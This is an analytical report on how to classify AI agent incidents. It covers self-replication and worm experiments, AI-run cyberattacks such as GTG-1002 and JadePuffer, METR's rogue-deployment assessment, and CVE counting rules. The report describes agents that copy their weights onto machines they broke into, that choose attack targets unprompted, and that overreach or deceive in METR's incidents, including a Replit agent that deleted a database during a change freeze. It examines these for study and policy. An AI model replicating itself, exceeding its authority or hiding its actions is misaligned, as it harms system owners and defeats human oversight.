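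Pan and colleagues had a reasonable answer to part of this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been testing pieces of the task under similar conditions and concluded that their models posed little risk, and the Fudan group wanted to see whether weaker models could do the whole thing. They also made the task harder than copying files by leaving necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing. Their working definition covers only a target that the agent "has access to", and by that definition they showed what they set out to show, which is good evidence on the second question. They argued that a copy could copy itself in turn but didn't test this, and the earlier paper's talk of a red line suggests more than either experiment could establish.

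The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead split replication into parts. Its RepliBench benchmark (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025) had 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, replicating onto new computers and staying there for a long time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. The models were good at tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's website, but they struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access.

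UK AISI was right not to claim that a model which passed every part of RepliBench could replicate itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that replication takes four stages and a model succeeds at each one 70 percent of the time. It will complete all four only 24 percent of the time, and less often if an early mistake makes the later stages harder. A developer could report good scores on every part for a model that usually fails at replication. RepliBench is now mainly of historical interest, since experiments in 2026 ran the stages together.

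### Copies of copies

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran the first experiment to combine breaking in with copying and then let the copies continue. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tracked each run through eight milestones. Four covered the break-in, from finding the target to gaining full control of it. The other four were finding the model files, transferring the weights, starting the model on the new machine and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success if it reached the last milestone.

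Copying was at least as hard as breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempted the task in 47 runs. It gained full control of the target in 30 of them and produced a working copy in 9, or 19 percent. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much smaller model, produced a working copy in 16 of 48 runs, or 33 percent. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate to 7 percent. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, especially since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, but it would be misleading in an estimate of how often an unmodified model replicates itself when asked.

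The highest number in the study, 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, is the rate at which the agent installed a different model. The researchers had it install Qwen's weights because it could not reach Claude's, which are on Anthropic's servers. GPT-5.4's 33 percent is also for installing a different model. These results show how well a strong model can break into a machine and set up an AI system there, and Palisade presents them as a guide to what open-weight models may soon do. But an agent that installs a different model has deployed software rather than replicated itself, and the new system may be much less capable than the agent that installed it.

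In a smaller number of runs, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and had the target machine download it from there instead of sending the weights itself, though nobody had suggested this. This happened most often with Claude Opus 4.6, which was installing Qwen's weights and so did not copy itself. If a Qwen agent has its own model downloaded this way, it has still copied itself, because it arranged for its own model and scaffold to run on a new machine. An investigator who looked only for a huge transfer between the two machines would miss it.

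For the chain experiment, the Palisade team rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and scaffold, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth, all without human intervention. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment. This is clear evidence on the third question, because each copy made the next one with its own weights.

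One successful chain doesn't show how often chains succeed, but Palisade's container experiments give some idea. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of attempts on the first link, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. The researchers restarted each link from a copy that had worked. If the links are independent and there are no retries, an unbroken chain of three should happen about once in a thousand attempts. This is a low estimate, because Qwen3.6-27B did better on the first link and a real worm could retry.

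The Toronto worm could retry, and that made a large difference. Guan and colleagues measured its three tasks separately:

- Detection: it correctly identified the target's weakness in 82 percent of attempts.
- Exploitation: it gained administrator control in 44 percent of attempts. Most of the failures came from malformed code and not from a bad plan.
- Replication: it launched a working copy on 88 percent of the hosts it had exploited.

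Multiplying the last two rates gives about 39 percent for a complete attempt, close to the estimate of about 37 percent by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Other copies then retried the hosts where earlier attempts had failed. In week-long runs, the worm exploited an average of 23.1 of the 33 hosts, or 70 percent. The paper's figure of 73.8 percent seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm found. The copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven at most.

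The Toronto experiments provide weaker evidence on whether a copy can run without the original. The 15 main runs did not test whether the worm could install its model on captured GPU machines, because the team had too few GPUs. Instead, each copy sent its model requests back through its parents to the machine where the run had started, which forwarded them to a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network. Unplugging that first machine would presumably have cut off every copy's access to the model.

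The team tested separately whether the agent could set up its model on a new machine, giving it administrator access to five hosts with real GPUs. In 30 of 32 attempts it launched a copy of the agent software, but in only 22, or 68.8 percent, did it also get the model running locally. No run combined this step with spreading through a network, so the claim that no single shutdown could stop the worm rests on the worm's design and this smaller test. The Toronto worm is better evidence than Palisade's chain that agent software can spread through a network, but weaker evidence that a model can copy its own weights from machine to machine.

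### Finding somewhere to run

Both experiments needed GPUs that most machines lack, which limits where a copy could run. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). They wrote that small models may be only months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

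The researchers had three separate main results. First, they, not an agent, connected 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a page of text would take about half an hour. Second, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Third, GLM-5.2, a stronger Chinese model, spread a model with 8 billion parameters across a sealed-off network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

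The third experiment has the same gap as Palisade's tests of Claude, because one model made the decisions and a different one spread. The small models that could run on such devices still make mistakes when they have to combine all the steps. Zhou and Freeman expect these models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

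An agent can pass on its notes as well as its weights and scaffold. 华尔街见闻 reports that when each generation passed its debugging notes to the next, the rate of successful installation rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. The weights and scaffold were the same, but the later copies spread better because they had better notes. Anyone preserving evidence from such an event should keep the text files as carefully as the model, since the files may explain why a worm that was failing in its first week succeeded in its second.

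The fourth question, about resources, is central to the rogue replication threat model, which METR published in 2024. METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. In this scenario, an AI model gets outside its developer's control through theft, a leak, an open release or its own actions. Agents running it make money or steal computing power, use that to run more copies, and hide the copies in so many places that the authorities cannot find and shut them all down.

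A single working copy falls well short of this because running a model costs money. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the rent of one A100, the GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needed, at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy that pays for its own computing power would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to stay online, and twice that to support a second copy. A copy that steals computing power avoids the bill, but the machine's owner may notice and wipe it. In either case, the population lasts only if it gains copies at least as fast as it loses them. METR's threat model therefore requires copies to keep obtaining computing power, by paying for it or stealing it, and to replace those that are shut down. An experiment that ends when a new copy first replies doesn't test this.

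AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release. If a developer confirmed that its system had made a working copy of itself, its policy might therefore not trigger any automatic response.

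### Why one copy and an outbreak need different labels

Epidemiologists describe spread with a number called R, and it works for worms too. Here R is the average number of further hosts on which each infected host starts a working copy. If one host is infected at the start and R stays constant, the expected number of new hosts in generation n is Rⁿ. The expected total, including the first host, is

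1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (R − 1).

The table compares R = 0.8 with R = 1.5.

| Generation | New hosts, R = 0.8 | Total, R = 0.8 | New hosts, R = 1.5 | Total, R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 58 | 171 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 3,325 | 9,974 |

After one generation, a worm with R = 0.8 looks much the same as one with R = 1.5. But the expected total for the first never goes above 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, while the expected total for the second keeps growing until the worm runs short of targets or somebody intervenes.

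A single observed copy is poor evidence of an outbreak. Suppose the number of onward copies each host makes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. The first host then makes at least one copy 55 percent of the time if R is 0.8 and 78 percent of the time if R is 1.5, so seeing one copy only slightly favours the higher value. A line of descent that reaches the fifth generation is much more informative, because it happens about 13 percent of the time if R is 0.8 and 60 percent if R is 1.5. An event that died out may still have involved a worm capable of causing an outbreak, since about 42 percent of worms with R = 1.5 die out on their own, usually early.

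A single copy shows that a system can replicate, whereas in an outbreak the number of copies is growing, so the two call for different responses. After a single copy, a security team can shut down one extra machine and concentrate on how it happened. In an outbreak, the team may never find every copy, but it can still shrink the outbreak by removing enough of them before they spread. If each copy makes an average of 1.5 more (R = 1.5), removing half the copies before they spread lowers R to 0.75. Most of the expected damage also comes from outbreaks. For its *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters in 2025. Their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they were asked to assume that AI had made elite hacking tools widely available.

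Neither of the main experiments gives a usable value of R, the average number of onward copies per host. Each machine in Palisade's chain had exactly one target, so R could not exceed 1 however capable the model was. The Toronto worm made 20.4 copies on average, and 21.4 hosts could have made them, counting the starting machine. The worm had taken over most of the network, but these figures give an R of 0.95, which would normally suggest that it was dying out. The calculation gives a number just below 1 for any outbreak that is over, because every host except the first has exactly one parent. Investigators should estimate R from the early hosts only, while targets are still plentiful, and leave out hosts that have not yet had time to make copies.

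Investigators also have to decide whether to count copies of the model or infected devices. A model running across 15 television boxes is one copy on 15 devices, much as Shoch and Hupp's worm was one program with many segments. Counting devices would suggest an outbreak when only one agent is running, but the device count still matters for cleanup because all 15 boxes have to be cleaned.

R does not measure speed, so a slow worm with a high R may give defenders more time than a fast one with an R barely above 1. With R = 1.5, the number of new infections doubles every 1.7 generations. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, so at that pace the number could double in under two hours. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its small network because each target required hundreds of model calls. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to double over days.

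### How much permissive targets prove

Critics say these experiments made replication too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told *The Guardian* that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", a comment that Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* repeats. He thought the research valuable but expected the results to look much less alarming in better-defended environments.

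The researchers' own descriptions support much of this. Each Palisade target had one simple weakness and no monitoring, and login details were stored where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. Every host on the Toronto network had at least one exploitable weakness, and the network had no active defences or internal barriers. Guan and colleagues accept that even basic barriers would have limited the worm substantially. Anthropic's simulated devices had an open port that required no login, so the researchers call those results an upper bound, as Saxton notes.

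Palisade replies that its main contribution is showing what happens after the break-in, and that other work measures hacking ability, which is improving anyway. Guan and colleagues say that the permissive network limits the maturity of their prototype but doesn't change the kind of threat it represents. Others point to how quickly models are improving. Success on Palisade's task rose from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An outside expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called that trajectory the "genuinely new" part, though the article's experts also thought it was too soon to panic.

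Both sides are right about different steps. Soft targets make it easier to get into a machine, but they make much less difference to whether an agent already inside can install its model, start it and launch another copy. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that agents can make running copies, and that those copies can make more. They provide little evidence about R on the real internet, which depends on how many weak machines a copy can find.

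At the Toronto worm's success rate of 39 percent per attempt, a copy has to try about 2.6 vulnerable hosts on average to produce one new copy, which keeps R at 1. Every host on the Toronto network was vulnerable. If only one host in 20 were vulnerable, for example, and the copy couldn't tell in advance which ones, it would have to try about 51. Each attempt takes hundreds of model calls and gives defenders another chance to notice. Palisade's researchers likewise think that finding reachable, weakly protected servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. A model that can run on the television boxes has far more potential hosts.

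The critics' argument is about forecasting, so it is weaker when applied to events that have already happened. If investigators find a working copy of an agent on a company's server, poor security may explain how the agent got in, but that is no reason to deny that it replicated.

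## Testing whether the AI system acted on its own

Every agent in the replication experiments copied itself because researchers had told it to. A classifier therefore has to test for autonomy separately from replication, and "autonomous" is too loose a word to test for. People use it when they are answering at least four different questions:

- Who set the goal? The goal is the result somebody wants, such as a ransom payment or a good test score. The operator's instructions to the agent usually settle this.
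- Who chose the target? A person may name an organisation and leave the agent to pick the machines, accounts and files inside it, so investigators need an answer for both levels.
- Who approved each step? Time-stamped messages show whether a person had to agree before the agent went on, or only read the results afterwards.
- Who authorised the action? Contracts, access rights and written orders show what the agent's operator and the owner of the affected system each allowed.

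An event can score high on one question and low on another. If a bank hires a firm to test its defences, and the firm leaves an agent attacking the bank's network overnight, nobody approves the individual steps, but the bank and the firm have authorised all of them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The founder had given the agent its work, but the freeze ruled out the deletion. Replit's agent therefore exceeded its authority, although it may have done far less without supervision than the bank's agent.

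### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations and had succeeded in a handful of cases. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the organisations and decided what data to take. They also gave approval before Claude broke into a network and before it used stolen credentials to go deeper.

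Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace of activity, the number of requests and patterns in them. It described the quantity as operations, work or effort in different places, and did not publish a count. The choice of unit matters a great deal, as a hypothetical intrusion shows.

| Unit | Agent | Person | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands run | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Hours worked | 6 | 2 | 75% |
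| Decisions that changed the course of the attack | 3 | 7 | 30% |

The agent's share of the commands or hours can also change for reasons unrelated to autonomy. If the agent ran twice as fast, it would need only three hours and its share of the time would fall to 60 percent, although nobody's role had changed. If it repeated a failing command 1,000 more times, its share of the commands would rise to 97.5 percent. Its share of the decisions is closest to what people want to know, but somebody has to judge which decisions count, so an investigator who reports this share should also list the decisions counted.

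Two worked examples in Anthropic's report allow a rough check of Claude's autonomy based on time. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore accounted for about 86 to 99 percent of the time, but a person gave all the approvals.

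The percentage may also overstate how much the AI did on its own. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so the total leaves out any work that people did with other tools. The group had also built ordinary software around Claude that tracked the attack and managed the move from one phase to the next, so some of the model's apparent independence may have come from fixed code.

Several security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group did not believe that attackers could get a model to do what they wanted 90 percent of the time when other users got refusals and nonsense. Anthropic's report partly supports Tentler. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made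 them up, including credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Beaumont's objection still holds, because nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the figure. Tentler's has weakened, because outside investigators have since examined several attacks in which models did most of the technical work.

### Commands and prompts in the Mexican breaches

One of those attacks hit nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit attributed it to a single hacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude Code ran about 75 percent of the remote commands, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*.

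This percentage at least has a known unit, commands. It can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent of "tactical work", although *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, sets the two side by side and calls the Mexican attack "majority AI automated much like GTG-1002". The hacker's role is clearer from other numbers in the Mexican case. The hacker entered 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and these produced 5,317 commands. That is 32 prompts per session and about five commands per prompt, so a person was directing the AI fairly closely.

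Counting commands can also hide decisions that a model made. Gambit's chief strategy officer, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, said ChatGPT had produced thousands of reports for the hacker specifying "exactly which internal targets to attack next". If the hacker read such a report and typed the command, an investigator counting commands would attribute the choice of target to the hacker, even though the model made it. The reverse also happens when a person dictates a step and the agent runs it. Investigators have to read the prompts to tell these cases apart.

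The attack on a Mexican water utility shows why the question about targets has to cover both the organization attacked and the systems inside it. A person chose the utility, but the security company Dragos, as quoted in *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, found that the attackers had "no prior objective" of reaching the systems that control physical equipment. Claude picked out those systems, the most dangerous part of the utility to attack, without being asked. It rated them a "crown jewel asset" and worked out a possible route to them.

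According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Their denials are relevant to what the hacker took and from whom, but not to whether the hacker or the AI system was making the decisions.

### The evidence in JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that it attributed to an operator it named JadePuffer. An agent broke into one server, moved to another, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. In *JADEPUFFER*, Michael Clark (2026) called this the first documented case of agentic ransomware, "driven end-to-end by a large language model". Clark gave four lines of evidence, some much stronger than others.

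The attack code was full of comments explaining each step and ranking the databases by value. Language models write such comments by default, while people rarely do in code they mean to use once. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but it doesn't show that the model acted on its own, because a person could have run the code by hand.

The timing is better evidence that no person was approving each step. After one failed login, the agent diagnosed the fault and sent a working 15-line correction within 31 seconds. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short period, and its corrections addressed the specific errors. A person could conceivably have clicked "approve" each time, but would hardly have had time to review the code.

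Clark also reported that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent had read ordinary prose on the target system and acted on its meaning. A conventional pattern-matching scanner would not do this, so the observation helps rule out a fixed script.

The remaining item, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, is inconclusive. It is a standard example in developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case nobody had checked where the ransom would go. But it also belongs to a live wallet with 737 transactions, and the operator may have supplied it. Clark could not tell which, because Sysdig had never seen the agent's instructions.

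Without the instructions, all this evidence concerns the third question, approval. Clark's later remarks suggest that a person set the goal and the target. He told CyberScoop, for *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that someone "still set up and pointed the operation", provided the servers and chose the victim. The agent also used a database login that it had not found on the victim's systems, which CyberScoop took as a sign that a person had obtained it earlier. By then some coverage had described the attack as running "without any human oversight", according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. "End-to-end" fairly described how the attack ran once it had started, but readers took it to cover the decision to attack as well.

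### One operator, many agents

Investigators could see much more of the October 2026 campaigns because the attackers had left their control panels open to the internet. Snorre Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, found more than 20 Cairn panels that were apparently in malicious use. Cairn is an open-source system that coordinates AI agents. Fagerland explained in *Inside Cairn* (2026) that a user supplies a target and an objective, and the agents look for weaknesses and try to break in.

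The most prolific user was a Chinese-speaking hacker whose instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Starting on 25 September, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at over 100 companies, according to a Reuters story published in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or $50 per successful break-in.

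This is the strongest evidence of unsupervised execution in any of these attacks. Fagerland watched for about two weeks and could see both what the hacker asked for and what the agents did. Reuters independently reviewed the records to identify the victims, and two of them, Deere and SharkNinja, acknowledged incidents. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the hacker had no further work to do after launching the agents. However, a person may have spent days compiling the list of sites, or sorting through the access afterwards, without leaving any trace in Cairn.

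The agents did choose targets at the lower level. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for other systems connected with the company and found an exposed control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported getting in through it.

The number of agents used in an attack does not show how autonomous the attack was. In The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), researchers at the security company TrendAI described servers from three separate attacks on Japan, all of which could be called "AI attacks". One attacker used a platform that split the work among 44 agents and tested weaknesses at at least 19 organisations, but a person could have approved every stage of that attack or none of them. In the second attack, a person led and used a model to plan and to build tools. In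 the third, AI only helped to write the tools.

No agent in the cases so far clearly chose which organisations to attack, but Unit 42 found one that did in a session from May 2026. The operator gave a DeepSeek model an initial task, and Unit 42 recovered no later instructions. The agent tried to exploit a weakness in one software product, judged the product a poor target, compared ten product families and switched to a different product. It then sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems it had found running that product and tried to break into the three it identified as vulnerable, but every attempt failed. Meanwhile, the same operator, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

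| Case | Who chose the organisations | Who approved the steps | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | People, at points of escalation | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
| Mexican breaches | Apparently a person | A person, prompting about once per five commands | The hacker's prompts and commands |
| JadePuffer | A person | Probably nobody | Captured code and its timing |
| October campaign | A person | Nobody, once it had begun | Exposed control panel |
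| Unit 42's case | The agent | Nobody, as far as the log shows | Session log |

A person set the overall goal in all five cases. The operators wanted the attacks and the owners of the attacked systems did not, so the authorisation question has the same answer each time. The cases differ in who chose the targets and who approved the steps. The agent that was most autonomous by those two measures did the least damage, so incidents need a severity grade as well as an autonomy score.

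### Rogue deployments and METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. None of the five attacks qualifies, since each operator knew about the agents and wanted them to run. The definition does not depend on who set the goal, so agents that secretly took over some of a developer's servers to finish a task the developer had given them would still count.

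For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. METR separately assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could get past the safeguards). It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to shut it down. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

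The companies could withdraw from the exercise without anyone being told, and they could redact non-public information. METR also acknowledged holding back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. What METR reported finding is therefore more informative than the absence of a finding.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also collects 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR selected 18 from its own capability evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. The list is therefore not a count of incidents at the four companies,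 though it is sometimes taken for one. It is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that publishes more will appear on it more often.

METR scored each incident on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, agents stayed within the task. In higher tiers, they got around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier they resisted an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier, judging how hard the same overreach would have been for a human and how hard the deception would have been to discover. Anthropic makes Claude, and almost half the incidents came from Anthropic's own documents,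 so a grader from a different developer would have been a useful check.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. But an agent that had successfully erased its logs would be much less likely to appear in such a collection, and METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

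### Whether the label should depend on intent

Applying METR's definition of a rogue deployment doesn't require knowing why the agents acted. Some people also want evidence that the model was pursuing its own aim before they say that an AI system acted on its own.

Their best argument is that the remedy depends on the cause. The attacker Unit 42 described was found out because the agent, asked to start a file server, started it in the wrong directory and exposed the attacker's entire workspace. The attacker had not authorised this and was harmed by it, but it looks like a mistake, and better permissions would prevent a repeat. If the agent had exposed the files to undermine its operator, better permissions would not solve the problem, and the same model might try something else in its next job. A label that ignores intent would put both events in one category.

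It could also shift blame. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. The model did most of the work without the malicious context. A headline saying that an AI attacked 30 organisations would leave out the operators, who had the motive.

The opposing view is that effects and authorisation are enough, because investigators can usually establish them but can rarely establish a motive. Sysdig could not see JadePuffer's instructions. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases and found that reports seldom recorded details such as approval requirements consistently. They could sort the cases into only two bands of autonomy, low and high, based on how much people were involved. Records that omit who approved an action are unlikely to show why a model took it. A chain of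 thought helps, but it can leave out what influenced the model.

Waiting for proof of intent also favours the developer, which holds most of the evidence and has reason to call an incident a "malfunction" rather than "misalignment". The victim's position is the same either way. Wang and colleagues found that what people could see, stop or undo depended on how the agent was deployed as well as on the model. All 12 of their failure types occurred at both low and high autonomy.

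The second view is the better basis for a label that people need during an incident, for the same reason that Spafford kept intent out of the definition of a worm. Its weakness is that authorisation is often vague. Operators seldom list everything an agent must not do, and an instruction such as "finish this by morning" might or might not permit using a colleague's password. A classifier can handle this by recording whether each action was "forbidden", "permitted" or "not addressed".

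Intent should still have its own entry, which should distinguish three claims, each needing more evidence than the last: that the agent had information showing the action was not allowed, that it took steps to hide the action, and that it was pursuing a goal nobody had given it. METR's two axes roughly cover the first two claims. Neither of these proves the third, since an agent may knowingly break a rule and hide it just to complete its assigned task.

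A developer can test the third claim by rerunning the situation with changes. If the agent breaks the rule only when the task is impossible otherwise, the assigned goal probably explains its behaviour. If it keeps working towards the same unassigned end after the task is complete, or across unrelated tasks, it is more likely to have an aim of its own. Outside investigators seldom have the model, instructions and original environment this test requires, so they will often have to leave the entry on motive blank.

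## Counting and disputing cases, as software vulnerability records do it

Counting AI agent incidents requires a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same case. Software security has had rules like this for decades, although they count flaws rather than attacks. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which CISA sponsors and MITRE runs, gives each publicly known flaw a number such as CVE-2020-19909.

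CVE numbering authorities (CNAs) assign most of the numbers, each within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are software suppliers that number flaws in their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports 458 CNAs in 40 countries in mid-2025.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, has another CNA assign the number.

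### Separate entries for identity, type and severity

A CVE number only identifies a flaw. A code from a second list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), gives its type. CWE-79, for example, is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 or more are "critical".

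Because of this separation, an analyst can correct the type or score in a CVE record without changing its number. CARO's malware names included the family, so analysts who moved a program to another family also had to rename it. A CNA can also publish a CVE record before it knows everything about the flaw. Since August 2026 it has been allowed to leave the type undetermined at first, as long as it adds one when it has enough information.

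### When one flaw gets one number

A CNA following the current rules works through roughly these steps:

1. Decide whether there is a vulnerability at all. Somebody must be able to exploit the flaw to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something, or to break a security policy. A bug with no security effect should not get a number.
2. Ask whether a developer could fix one flaw and leave the other in place. If so, each gets its own number. If the CNA can't tell, it should assign one number.
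3. Merge flaws that depend on each other completely. If one memory error happens only when another error has already happened, they count as one vulnerability.
4. If several products have the problem, ask whether they share the vulnerable code. If they do, one number covers them all. If their developers made the same mistake separately, each product gets a number. If the CNA can't tell, it should assign separate numbers.
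5. If products are vulnerable because they use another product's function or specification, ask whether there is a secure way to use it. If there is, each vulnerable product gets a number. If there isn't, a single number covers the problem. In doubt, the CNA should again assign separate numbers.

The CVE Program used to count vulnerabilities by type of flaw. Its *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed counting by independent fixes instead. This test is easier to settle, because people can argue at length about a flaw's type, but a developer can usually find out whether one patch removes two problems. Under the rules, CNAs merge doubtful cases in step 2 but split them in steps 4 and 5. Because these rules are written down, two CNAs with the same doubts should arrive at the same count.

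Suppose an agent breaks into five organisations in one campaign. It enters A, B and C through a flaw in a file-transfer program, and D and E through a flaw in remote-login software. The campaign involves two CVE numbers, one for each flaw, and would still involve two if the agent had broken into 500 organisations through the same flaws. But small changes to the technical facts change the count.

| What investigators find | CVE numbers involved |
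|---|---|
| Each route uses one flaw | 2 |
| The second route combines two flaws, and a developer could fix either one alone | 3 |
| D and E run different login products that share the same vulnerable code | 2 |
| D and E run different login products whose developers made the same mistake separately | 3 |
| The agent entered D and E with stolen passwords | 1 |

If the file-transfer flaw in the last row already had a CVE number, the agent's break-ins at five organisations would have added no entry to the CVE list.

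### What happens in a dispute

Someone who disagrees with a record first goes to the CNA that issued it and can then appeal to the Roots above it. The CNA may correct the record or reject it. Nobody should use a rejected record's number any more, but the record stays on the list so that anyone who looks it up can see it is invalid. If a dispute is valid but the CNA won't change its record, another authority adds a "disputed" tag, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, and members of the CVE programme must show it, with the explanation, whenever they display the record.

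Disputes are rare. Of the 40,480 records numbered for 2025, 120 (about 0.3 percent) were tagged as disputed in early January 2026, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). CNAs had rejected only 18 records after a dispute, compared with 82 for 2024. The author, a member of the CVE Board, suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that disputing one may take so much effort that few people bother.

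### The curl project and CVE-2020-19909

One of the best-known disputes concerns curl, a free program for transferring data. In July 2019 a user reported that curl mishandled very large values in the option that sets how many seconds it waits before retrying a failed transfer. Curl multiplied the value by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a result too large to store wrapped around to a small one. Someone who asked for a delay of about 585 million years could get a retry almost at once. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, told the user that this was a bug but not a security problem. The project fixed it two days later.

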